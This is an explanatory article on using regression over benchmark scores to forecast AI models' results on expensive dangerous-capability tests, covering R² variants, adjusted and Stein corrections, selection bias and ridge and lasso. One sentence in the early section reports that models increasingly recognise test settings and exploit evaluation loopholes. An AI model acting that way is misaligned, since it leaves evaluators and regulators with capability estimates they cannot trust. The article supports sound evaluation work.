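# Regression forecasts of AI model capability from benchmark scores, and whether they hold for new model generations

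## What is forecast, from what data, and how success is measured

Developers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, in mathematics or programming for example, with a rule for scoring the answers. A script can put a thousand multiple-choice science questions to a model overnight, but testing whether the model helps a novice towards a biological weapon may need volunteers, expert graders and a lot of time. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so researchers have tried to estimate results on tests that are hard to run from results on tests that are easy to run. They usually use regression, a statistical method that fits an equation linking one quantity to several others.

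The data for such a regression form a table with one row per AI model. Most columns hold benchmark scores, which are the predictors. One more column holds the target, which is the quantity the forecaster wants to know, such as the score on a cyber-attack test or the rate at which a model takes unsafe actions. The table includes target values for older models, and the regression estimates the missing value for a new model.

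Real tables of benchmark scores have many gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, but could fill only 7.6% of the cells. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the emptiest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Two benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common. Scores can also move by 1 to 3 points from run to run for the same model and prompts, and a different test harness (the software that poses the tasks and marks the answers) can shift a score by more than 5 points. This variation limits the precision a forecast can sensibly claim.

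### Why predict a test result at all

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how evaluators usually test an existing model for dangerous capabilities. They list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, they trigger some action, such as withholding release. Some of these tests are "human uplift" studies, which measure how much the model helps people do a harmful task. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, evaluating a model on ordinary benchmarks can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. A study with human participants will presumably cost more and take longer.

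According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even a rough early estimate of the test results could help a company in that position decide which tests to run first, or which precautions to prepare while testing continues.

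The estimate can be no better than the scores the regression is fitted to predict. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but a failed test does not set an upper bound. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If past scores understate what past models could do, a regression fitted to them will repeat the error in its forecasts, and no measure of statistical fit will reveal it.

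A second reason to predict results is to test how well evaluators understand a model. Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI. Someone, typically the developer's own evaluation team, receives a model's results on an initial set of tests and must predict its results on a separate set without running them. A judge then compares the predictions with what the model does. Chan reasons that users will put a model into far more situations than evaluators can try, so evaluators need to know how their results generalise. If they cannot predict results on further tests, they probably cannot predict the model's behaviour in real use either.

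Chan works this through for an imaginary licensing regime. A regulator builds new tests of the same general kind as the developer's, describes them in detail, and asks the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each. A developer that scores near 50%, no better than chance, has shown that it does not know what its own evaluations mean. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block deployment. Chan acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. The regulator could run more tests and skip the predictions, and perhaps nobody predicts well, in which case the regulator would learn little from grading individual developers. A regression on benchmark scores is one way to make these predictions, with the advantage that others can check the calculations.

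### The regression equation and R²

With p predictors, the multiple regression equation for model i is

$$\hat{y}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip}$$

Here ŷᵢ is the estimated target and xᵢ₁ to xᵢₚ are the model's scores on the p benchmarks. Each β is a coefficient. β₁, for example, is the number of points by which the estimate rises when the first benchmark score goes up by one point and the others stay where they are; β₀ is a constant. The residual is the actual target minus the estimate, yᵢ − ŷᵢ. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting, takes the n models whose targets are known and picks the coefficients that make the sum of their squared residuals as small as possible. (Statisticians call the fitted equation a "model" too, which invites confusion when the rows are AI models; "regression" is the safer word.)

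An invented example with five models and a single benchmark is small enough to do by hand. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Target | Estimate | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 25 | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| E | 60 | 20 | 23 | −3 | 9 |

The mean benchmark score is 40 and the mean target is 15. To get the coefficient, multiply each model's distance from the benchmark mean by its distance from the target mean and add up the products, which gives 400; then divide by the sum of the squared benchmark distances, 1,000. The coefficient is 0.4 and the constant is 15 − 0.4 × 40 = −1, so the estimate is −1 + 0.4 × benchmark. (A model with a benchmark score of zero would get an estimate of −1%, which is impossible. Many researchers avoid this by fitting an S-shaped curve,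 or by stretching the percentage scale near 0 and 100 before they fit a line.)

The standard measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SSE}{SST}$$

SSE, the sum of squared errors, is 90 in the table. SST, the total sum of squares, adds up the squared distances of the targets from their mean, so it is 100 + 0 + 25 + 100 + 25 = 250. R² is therefore 1 − 90/250 = 0.64, meaning the regression accounts for 64% of the variance. This is the in-sample R², because it is calculated on the same five models used to fit the coefficients. It cannot be negative, because least squares fits this data at least as well as a flat line at the mean of the targets, which has an R² of zero. In-sample R² also tends to make the regression look better than it is when p is large relative to n, a problem that adjusted R² addresses.

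### R² on new models

Suppose three new models, F, G and H, score 70, 80 and 90 on the benchmark. The equation gives estimates of 27, 31 and 35. The models then score 36, 46 and 41 on the expensive test. The errors are 9, 15 and 6 points, so the SSE is 81 + 225 + 36 = 342.

For the same forecasts and outcomes, R² depends on which mean is used in the denominator. The mean of the three new targets is 41, and their squared distances from it sum to 25 + 25 + 0 = 50, so R² = 1 − 342/50 = −5.84. If the mean of the five old models, 15, is used instead, the squared distances sum to 441 + 961 + 676 = 2,078, and R² is about 0.84, which is better than the in-sample figure.

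R² is one minus the ratio of the regression's total squared error to that of a constant guess, so it is negative whenever the regression's error is larger. Papers disagree about which constant to use. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015), written for chemists who predict the properties of molecules from measured features, recommends the mean of the new cases. No other constant fits those cases better, so this choice gives the lowest R² and is the conservative one. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) instead uses the mean of the data used to fit the regression, because it compares two forecasts that somebody could have made beforehand, when the mean of the new cases was not yet known.

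For AI models, the second definition is more principled but also more misleading. The derivation by Hawinkel and colleagues assumes that old and new cases have the same expected value. This assumption fails when capability rises from year to year, and the old mean becomes a weak baseline that anybody could beat by guessing "higher than last year". In the example, the 0.84 reflects that the regression anticipated a rise, while the −5.84 reflects that it did not place the new models accurately within their own narrow range. A reader who is not told which mean an out-of-sample R² uses cannot know which of these to conclude.

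Sometimes it doesn't matter which mean is used. If the target were a rate of unsafe actions, and the developer had trained the new models to avoid them, F, G and H might score 12, 20 and 16. The errors would be −15, −11 and −19, and R² would be about −21 against the new models' mean and −19 against the old models' mean.

Some analysts report the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes and call it R². For the original three new models that figure is 0.25, but it doesn't reflect that every estimate was too low, because a correlation ignores any constant gap. Alexander and colleagues reject this practice for new data. They also show that R² depends on how spread out the cases are. In their illustration, adding points over a wider range raised R² from 0.49 to 0.79 without changing the typical error. The models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion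 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that far apart are easy to tell apart, so doing so is little evidence that a regression can separate two leading models.

For these reasons, it helps to also report the typical error in the target's own units. The root mean squared error (the square root of SSE divided by the number of cases) is 10.7 points for F, G and H. Neither figure shows whether forecasts were too high or too low, which matters because, as Chan argues, underestimating a dangerous capability may be worse than overestimating it. He adds, though, that a regulator who punished only underestimates would teach developers to guess high. He also suggests comparing forecasts with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which would be a harder baseline to beat than any constant mean.

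### Two forecasting tasks

The forecasts described so far estimate a target for an existing model whose benchmark scores are known, which is useful in the weeks between the end of training and release. Forecasting a model that nobody has built is a different task. Its benchmark scores are also unknown, so the forecaster has to predict them first and then put the predictions into the regression equation.

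The online textbook section *5.6 Forecasting with regression* makes a similar distinction for economic data. Ex-post forecasts use predictor values that have already been observed, while ex-ante forecasts use only what was available in advance. The textbook does not count ex-post forecasts as genuine, because next quarter's income and consumption figures arrive together. With AI models, scores on benchmarks that are cheap to run can arrive before the score on an expensive one, so the known-scores task is a genuine forecast as long as nobody has yet seen the target score.

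In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of forecasting from a release date. They point out that some earlier methods can't make forecasts for a new line of models until someone has run several benchmarks on it. Their method first uses a straight line, fitted to the best models of each period, to turn the date into a general measure of capability, such as a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It then uses an S-shaped curve, fitted to all the models, to turn that measure into a score on the target benchmark. This lets them forecast scores for future dates, but it adds a second source of error.

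The textbook's approximate 95% prediction interval widens as a model's benchmark score moves away from the average of the old data. In the five-model example, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate at the average score of 40, and about 21 points at a score of 90. An exact calculation that allows for there being only five models increases the 21 to about 34. *9.3 Forecasting*, from the same textbook, notes that such intervals leave out any uncertainty in the predictors, including the benchmark score here. If the 90 were a guess and the model actually scored 75, the estimate would shift by another 6 points.

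### Why AI models make a poor sample

Textbook regression formulas assume that the cases are independent draws from one population. AI models fit this assumption poorly, and there are few of them. Data are scarcest for the expensive targets, which are the ones worth forecasting. Pimpale and colleagues had 38 models for testing their methods on past data, 17 for their cybersecurity and software forecasts, and eight for a test of machine-learning research.

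The models are also related. A model family is a set of models that one developer builds in much the same way, often with overlapping training data, but that differ in size or later tuning. If one member does unexpectedly well on the target, the others probably will too, so ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged variants of the same model because one variant's score could otherwise be predicted almost directly from another's. Even so, five developers account for 63 of their 84 models.

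Models released in the same period and trained by broadly similar methods form a generation. The next generation is usually stronger than any model in the table, so the forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the data rather than fill a gap within it. The benchmarks also change, because developers often report new models on different ones from the old models. Moreover, the known AI models are not a random sample, a problem that chemists also face with known molecules. Alexander and colleagues warn that, for this reason, cross-validation, which repeatedly withholds part of the data and predicts it from the rest, tends to be too optimistic for molecules.

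Several kinds of evidence help show whether such regressions work. Algebra and simulation can show how much of a good fit would arise by chance alone. Tests on randomly withheld scores show whether a regression can predict missing scores for existing models. Backtests fit a regression to models released before some date and predict results for those released after it, which shows whether the relation held across a past change of generation. Forecasts published before the outcome is known guard against hindsight. Observed links between benchmark scores and failure rates can show that there is a basis for prediction, but not that the link will last.

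## Why adding predictors inflates the fit, and what adjusted R² corrects

A forecaster with one useful benchmark will usually want to add others, and public tables contain hundreds. Each added benchmark raises in-sample R² or leaves it unchanged, even if the benchmark is unrelated to the target.

Adding a predictor cannot lower R², because least squares minimises the SSE. Giving the new predictor a coefficient of zero and leaving the other coefficients alone would reproduce the old estimates, so the new SSE cannot be larger than the old one. The SST depends only on the targets and stays the same. In practice, R² nearly always rises, because almost any column of numbers will have some chance correlation with the residuals from the old equation.

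The five invented models from the previous section, A to E, had an R² of 0.64 with one benchmark. Suppose someone rolls a die for each model, gets 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5, and enters the rolls as a second predictor. Least squares gives the die a coefficient of about 2.4, so each pip adds about 2.4 points to a model's estimated target. The SSE falls from 90 to about 62 and R² rises to 0.75. Most of the improvement comes from the coincidence that model C, which had scored 5 points below its estimate, also rolled the lowest number. Two more columns of die rolls would almost certainly take R² to exactly 1, because the regression would then have five coefficients (counting the constant), enough to fit five targets exactly.

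Geometry gives the average size of this effect. Subtracting the mean from the n targets leaves n numbers that sum to zero, so they form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The squared length of this vector is the SST. Each predictor, with its own mean subtracted, is another vector in that space. The p predictors span p dimensions, and least squares projects the target vector onto them. R² is the squared length of the projection divided by the SST.

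Now suppose that the target has no relation to any predictor, and that its values are independent draws from a normal distribution. Its arrow is then equally likely to point in any direction. On average each of the n − 1 perpendicular directions gets the same share of the squared length, so the p directions that the predictors span get

$$E(R^2) = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

If the predictors are pure noise, R² still averages k/(n − 1) for k predictors and n models. With 10 predictors and 20 models, that is 10/19, or about 0.53, so the regression appears to explain more than half the variance. The standard deviation across datasets is about 0.15, so an R² of 0.65 would be unremarkable. Kircher (2015), in *Estimation of the Squared Population Cross-Validity Under Conditions of Predictor Selection*, takes the same formula from a textbook by Pedhazur and notes that it reaches 1 when there is one fewer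 predictor than cases.

### Deriving adjusted R²

Psychologists ran into this problem when they used scores on a battery of tests to predict how people would do in a job or a course. Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, traces the first correction in the psychological literature to a 1931 paper by Larson, who gave no derivation. Wherry supplied one the same year and improved the formula.

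They were trying to estimate the population R². This is the share of the target's variance that the best possible linear equation would account for, if unlimited data from the same source were available to fit it:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{\sigma^2_{y}}$$

Here σ²_y is the variance of the target and σ²_ε is the variance that remains around the ideal equation. In-sample R² uses SST/n and SSE/n in place of these two variances, and both are too small on average. SST/n is slightly too small because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, and no other constant lies closer to those n targets. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this. SSE/n falls short by more, because least squares has adjusted p coefficients and a constant to bring the estimates near these particular targets. In the geometric picture, the residuals have only n − p − 1 dimensions left to vary in, so the SSE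 averages (n − p − 1)σ²_ε. Dividing it by n − p − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. Putting both corrected estimates into the definition gives

$$R^2_{adj} = 1 - \frac{SSE/(n-p-1)}{SST/(n-1)} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

When R² equals its noise-only average, p/(n − 1), adjusted R² is zero. For models A to E, adjusted R² falls from 0.52 with the benchmark alone to 0.51 when the die is added as a predictor, so the correction slightly more than cancels the apparent gain in fit.

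This formula goes by several names. Statisticians often call it Ezekiel's. Others call it Wherry's, although Herzberg points out that Wherry's original had n − p where the modern version has n − p − 1. Econometricians often associate it with Henri Theil, and statistical software generally labels the result "adjusted R²".

Suppose a forecaster fits a regression to 20 models, using 10 benchmarks as predictors, and gets an in-sample R² of 0.80. The adjusted R² is 1 − 0.20 × 19/9 = 0.58. With 200 models and everything else the same, it would be 1 − 0.20 × 199/189 = 0.79, so the correction would be small.

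### How well the fitted equation predicts

The adjusted R² of 0.58 estimates how well the ideal equation would fit the population, not how well the fitted regression will predict the next batch of models. The forecaster has ten coefficients estimated from 20 models. Each is off by some chance amount, and on a new model those errors add to the error that even the ideal equation would make. Kennedy, in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, calls confusion between the two a persistent problem in psychology, where researchers commonly used Wherry's formula to estimate predictive accuracy.

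The Stein formula estimates the predictive R² of the equation actually fitted:

$$R^2_{pred} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}\right)\left(\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}\right)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\right)(1-R^2)$$

Charles Stein published this formula in 1960, and Richard Darlington published an equivalent version in 1968. The factor (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) is the correction already in adjusted R². The factor (n − 2)/(n − p − 2) allows for the errors in the p coefficients, which grow quickly as p approaches n. The factor (n + 1)/n allows for the error in estimating the average level. The result is one minus the ratio of the expected squared error on a new case to the variance of the target in the population. It is therefore an out-of-sample R² with the population mean as the baseline.

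For 20 models and 10 benchmarks, the equation leaves 20% of the variance in its own data unexplained. The ideal equation would leave about 42%. Errors in the coefficients multiply that by 18/8, to 95%, and the last factor, 21/20, raises it to 99.75%. The predictive R² is therefore 0.00, so a regression that seems to explain 80% of the variance should do no better on new models than guessing the average every time.

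The usual significance test would not reveal this. Ten noise predictors reach an R² of 0.80 or more in only about 3% of tables with 20 models, so the regression passes the conventional 5% test for having some real relation to the target. That relation probably exists, but 20 models are too few to estimate ten coefficients accurately enough to use it. A forecaster who chose a single benchmark in advance and got an R² of only 0.60 could expect a predictive R² of 0.53.

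The inflation shrinks quickly as more AI models are added to the sample. The table below varies only the number of models, with 10 predictors and an in-sample R² of 0.80 throughout.

| Models | Average R² from noise alone | Adjusted R² | Predictive R² (Stein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

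Using the fitted equation instead of the ideal one lowers R² by one point when there are 200 models, and reduces it to zero when there are 20. Forecasts of expensive AI tests usually have to rely on small samples like those near the top of the table.

### Choosing a correction formula

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to both formulas and compared them by simulation. They invent a population whose true R² is known, draw thousands of small samples from it, and see which formula comes closest. (Much of this literature uses "shrinkage" for the loss of fit, not for pulling coefficients towards zero.)

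Yin and Fan (2001), in *Estimating R2 Shrinkage in Multiple Regression*, sorted the formulas into those that estimate the population R² and those that estimate how well the fitted equation predicts. They found that ordinary adjusted R² was probably not the best estimator of the population R², because a formula by Pratt had lower average error in most conditions. For estimating how well the equation predicts, they preferred a formula by Browne.

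Karch (2020), in *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared*, compared 20 estimators of population R² on samples of 10 to 150 cases with two, five or ten predictors, drawing 100,000 datasets for each combination. Adjusted R² is slightly biased because it uses the ratio of two variance estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. With 10 cases and five predictors, it was too low by up to 0.05, and Pratt's formula by up to 0.09. Only the exact Olkin–Pratt estimator, a more complicated formula from 1958, was unbiased in every combination. Yin and Fan had not tested it because researchers believed it was too hard to compute, but Karch found a fast method.

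Adjusted R² with negative values set to zero had the lowest average squared error across all of Karch's conditions, but an unbiased estimator is better for someone averaging results over many studies. A forecaster with a single regression has some reason to prefer a low squared error. In the running example the choice makes little difference, since Olkin–Pratt gives 0.61 and adjusted R² gives 0.58.

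The prediction formulas disagree by much more. Browne's formula, which Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, gives in a rearranged form, is

$$\rho_c^2 = \frac{(n-p-3)\rho^4 + \rho^2}{(n-2p-2)\rho^2 + p}$$

where ρ² stands for the population R², which the user has to estimate first. With the adjusted value of 0.58, the answer for 20 models and 10 benchmarks is 0.33. Stein's formula gave 0.00.

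Most of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Browne's formula estimates the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Chance errors in the ten coefficients spread the forecasts too widely, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. Neither this extra spread nor a constant error in every forecast changes the squared correlation. The forecasts can therefore be somewhat useful for ranking new models even if they are worthless as estimates of the models' scores. Moving each forecast about halfway back to the mean would remove most of the gap. Ridge regression, covered in the next section, shrinks the coefficients for similar reasons.

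Stein's figure is more relevant to a forecast of the score itself. Browne's formula needs a corrected R² as its input, but Walker uses the in-sample value, which would give 0.63 in the running example. *adjust_Rsq*, a function for the statistical language R, instead applies Browne's formula to a version of Pratt's estimate. Walker also ranks formulas by how close they come to the in-sample R², which favours whichever one corrects least, so his ranking is weak evidence for Browne's formula.

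Another formula, by Lord and Nicholson, gives 0.35. Herzberg explains that it treats the predictor values as fixed. It therefore estimates how well the equation would predict if new models had the same benchmark scores as the old ones and only the chance part of the target changed. That assumption is wrong here because new AI models have different scores.

| Formula | What it estimates | 20 models | 200 models |
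|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample R² | Fit to the same data | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Olkin–Pratt | Fit of the ideal equation | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Adjusted R² | Fit of the ideal equation | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Lord–Nicholson | Prediction, same predictor values | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Browne | Squared correlation on new cases | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Stein | Predictive R² on new cases | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Yin and Fan also found that the ratio of cases to predictors affected the formulas' accuracy most, and that correlation among the predictors made little difference. This matters for AI benchmarks, which are strongly correlated. In ordinary least squares, ten benchmarks that measure nearly the same skill still count as ten predictors. They add as much coefficient error to the forecasts as ten unrelated benchmarks would, while the duplicates barely improve the ideal equation.

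### Ten cases per predictor

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per predictor (Schmitt and Ployhart, 1999, cited in Kircher). Under this rule, Pimpale and colleagues' largest sample, 38 models, would allow three predictors. Their 17 models for the cybersecurity and software forecasts would allow one, and their eight for machine-learning research would allow none. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models would allow eight of the 133 benchmarks in their table.

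With 10 predictors and 100 cases, which just meets the rule, the three factors in Stein's formula multiply to 1.25, so the unexplained share of variance is a quarter larger on new cases than in the sample. If the in-sample R² is 0.80, the unexplained share grows from 0.20 to 0.25 and the predictive R² is 0.75, which is a small loss. If the in-sample R² is 0.50, the predictive R² is 0.37. If it is 0.20, the predictive R² is 0.00, so an equation can satisfy the rule and still predict nothing.

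The rule can also be too strict. A regression with eight models and one benchmark breaks it, but if the in-sample R² is 0.90, the predictive R² is still 0.84. The number of cases needed depends on how strong the relation is, which a fixed ratio does not account for. The formula needs only n, p and R², so there is little reason to use the rule instead. Even when planning a study, before any R² exists, it is better to guess a plausible R² and use the formula.

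### Searching for good predictors

All these calculations assume that the analyst chose the predictors before looking at the targets. But analysts often try many benchmarks and keep those that work. The p in the formulas then counts only the benchmarks they kept, although every benchmark they tried could have fit the noise by chance.

Suppose 20 models are scored on 50 benchmarks that are all unrelated to the target and to one another. A single benchmark chosen in advance would have an average R² of 1/19, or about 0.05, but the best of the 50 will have an R² of 0.29 or more about half the time. If only that benchmark is reported, and p is set to 1, an R² of 0.29 gives an adjusted R² of 0.25 and a Stein estimate of 0.17. The population R² is zero, and for new models the equation will predict slightly worse than the mean.

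The statistician David Freedman published the best-known demonstration in 1983. He generated 100 cases with 50 predictors and a target, all of them independent random numbers. He ran a regression on all 50 predictors, kept those that passed a lenient test of significance, and ran a second regression on the survivors using the same data. Freedman could only repeat this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, a blog post with its code, repeated it 1,000 times, keeping predictors with a p-value below 0.25. (A p-value is the probability that noise alone would give a result at least as strong.)

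| Average over 1,000 repetitions | All 50 predictors | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The F statistic compares the variance a regression explains with the variance it leaves unexplained, adjusting for the number of predictors, and is close to 1 for noise. It is about 1 for the regression on all 50 predictors, whose R² of 0.50 matches the average for pure noise (50/100 rather than 50/99, because Alexej left out the constant). The adjusted R² would be about zero.

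After screening, the same noise appears to show a real relationship. About a quarter of the predictors, 12 or 13, should pass the test by chance. The predictors that passed gave an R² of 0.31, whereas the same number chosen in advance would average about 0.13. Entering 12.5 predictors into the usual formula gives an adjusted R² of roughly 0.21, and Stein's formula gives about 0.09. A reader who saw only the regression run after screening would find a modest R², a respectable number of cases per predictor and a convincing p-value.

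Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, examined how the search affects individual coefficients. They used 40 cases, 20 noise predictors and stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time instead of 95%. With a stricter entry threshold of 0.05, the figure would be 0%, because the procedure would select only predictors whose intervals exclude zero.

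Stepwise selection also exaggerates the effects of predictors that are real but weak. In a second simulation, one predictor had a true coefficient of 0.05, but its estimate averaged 0.168 when the procedure selected it, because it tended to be selected only in samples where chance had exaggerated its effect. Lukacs and colleagues think most methods that choose a single best equation from a small sample, not just stepwise selection, would do much the same. They recommend averaging over many candidate equations instead.

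Adjusted R² can also be inflated when some of the candidate predictors are real. This matters because AI benchmarks are usually related to the target, whereas these populations are mostly or entirely noise. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, mixed real predictors with noise. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected variables was noise, especially when there were many candidates relative to the number of cases, and adjusted R² was highly inflated. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (the first author is a different Freedman), found that false selections became a practical concern once there was more than one variable for every four cases. With 38 AI models, ten candidate benchmarks are enough to exceed that ratio.

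Kennedy tested several formulas for correcting R² after a search for the best predictors, using samples of 30, 70 and 150 simulated students and choosing the best five, six or seven of nine predictors each time. Adjusted R² was almost always the most biased guide to prediction, and Stein's formula was the best in 12 of 18 conditions. The support for Stein's formula is weaker than this suggests, because part of its success is probably two errors cancelling. Kennedy measured prediction by squared correlation, which Stein's formula tends to underestimate, while the search pushes estimates up. Dropping a few of nine predictors is also a very mild search. Kennedy cites earlier work by Rencher and Pun in which selection could double the expected R².

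Another approach is to adjust for every candidate predictor. Kircher describes a comparison by Schmitt and Ployhart in which the least biased estimates came from using the total number of candidates and the R² of the regression on all of them. In Alexej's simulation, this would mean using p = 50 and R² = 0.50, and the adjusted value would correctly be near zero. But this approach requires more cases than candidates. With 133 benchmarks and 84 models, the full regression fits perfectly and the formulas divide by a negative number.

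Correcting for a search among predictors also requires knowing how many candidates there were. An analyst who looks at scatter plots of 30 benchmarks and enters the best three has searched 30, and so has one who picks three because a colleague's earlier plots of the same models looked promising. Trying several versions of the target, or dropping a model that fits poorly, has a similar effect. If the search follows a written procedure, an analyst can repeat all of it within each round of cross-validation, but no formula can correct for unrecorded choices.

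### One population

Even without a search, every formula here assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. If they don't, the corrections have no basis. The formulas also treat n as a count of independent cases, which models from one family are not. Stein's formula further assumes that the predictors and the target jointly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for percentages that bunch up near 0 or 100. Violating either of these last two assumptions makes the corrections inexact.

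In the invented example, Stein's method implies that the one-benchmark equation fitted to models A to E has a typical error of about 7.3 points on further models from the same population. The equation's typical error on models F, G and H was 10.7 points. A larger sample of models like A to E would have made the fitted line more precise, but it would not have shown that models like F, G and H lay above it.

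## Shrinkage and capability factors

Stein's formula estimates how badly a regression will do on new models, but it doesn't improve the regression. A forecaster can improve it by shrinking the coefficients towards zero or by replacing many benchmarks with a few summary scores. Both methods make use of the way benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together.

### Why separate coefficients are unstable

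Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95 across the old models. The analyst standardises both, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a coefficient is now the number of points the forecast rises per standard deviation. The variance of each least-squares coefficient is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n(1-r^2)}$$

where r is the correlation between the benchmarks and σ²_ε is the variance around the ideal equation. If r is 0.95, then 1 − r² is 0.0975, and the variance is about ten times what it would be for uncorrelated benchmarks. With 20 models and a typical residual of 8 points, each coefficient has a standard error of about 5.7 points instead of 1.8.

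The cause is that a model's standardised scores on the two benchmarks are usually close. Their sum has a variance of 3.9, while their difference has a variance of only 0.1. Least squares can therefore estimate the sum of the two coefficients quite precisely, but it must estimate their difference from small gaps between the scores, some of which are run-to-run noise. One sample of 20 models might give coefficients of 9 and −3, and another −1 and 7.

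Both pairs of coefficients add up to 6, so for a new model one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks, both equations forecast a score 6 points above the mean. This is why Yin and Fan could find that correlation among predictors made little difference to the loss of fit. The errors in the coefficients cancel as long as new models keep to the old pattern of correlation. But for a model one standard deviation above average on the first benchmark and average on the second, one equation adds 9 points and the other subtracts 1. A developer that starts training heavily on one skill could easily produce such a model.

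### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2$$

The first term is the mean squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not apply to the constant β₀. The analyst has to standardise the benchmark scores first, or the penalty would depend on whether a score of 60% is entered as 0.6 or 60.

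Ridge shrinks some combinations of benchmarks much more than others. For the pair above, think of the two coefficients as a shared part (the effect of doing well on both) and a difference part. Ridge multiplies each part by

$$\frac{d}{d+\lambda}$$

where d is the variance of the scores in that direction. On the correlation scale, d is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 for the shared direction and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the difference. (These are half the variances of the sum and difference, because the directions have unit length.) With λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the shared part by 1.95/2.05, or 0.95, and the difference part by 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. It keeps nearly all of what the data show clearly and discards two-thirds of what they barely show.

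For coefficients of 9 and −3, this shrinkage reduces their sum from 6 to about 5.7 and their difference from 12 to 4, which gives new coefficients of about 4.85 and 0.85. The second coefficient is now positive, so a higher score on the second benchmark no longer lowers a model's forecast.

The sum of the multipliers is roughly the number of free coefficients the regression still has. Here it is 0.95 + 0.33 = 1.28 instead of 2. For ten benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.95, the sum is about 4 with the same penalty and about 1.8 with a penalty of 0.5. The previous section's forecaster had 20 models, which were too few to fit ten free coefficients but enough for two.

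Analysts don't know the best λ in advance, so they usually try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest cross-validation error. If λ is too small, the coefficients remain noisy, and if it is too large, every forecast ends up near the mean.

### The lasso

The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients instead of their squares:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

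The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so it also selects predictors. This is useful to someone who has 133 benchmarks but wants to run only five. Because the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, it tends to exaggerate them less than stepwise selection does.

Its choice among near-duplicates is arbitrary, though. Suppose two benchmarks were identical and the best total coefficient were 6. Giving all 6 to the first, all 6 to the second, or 3 to each would produce the same forecasts and the same lasso penalty, since the absolute values add up to 6 every time. The lasso has no reason to prefer any of these. (Ridge does: its penalty is 36 for 6 and 0, but 18 for 3 and 3, so it splits the coefficient evenly.)

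When the benchmarks are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep whichever one correlates better with the target in the sample. With 20 models, two correlations whose true values are both about 0.7 can easily differ by 0.05 by chance. From the sample that gave 9 and −3, a lasso with λ = 0.5 keeps only the first benchmark. From the sample that gave −1 and 7, it keeps only the second. If the lasso keeps the programming benchmark and drops the mathematics one, that is therefore weak evidence that the target depends on programming and not on mathematics.

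### Replacing benchmarks with capability factors

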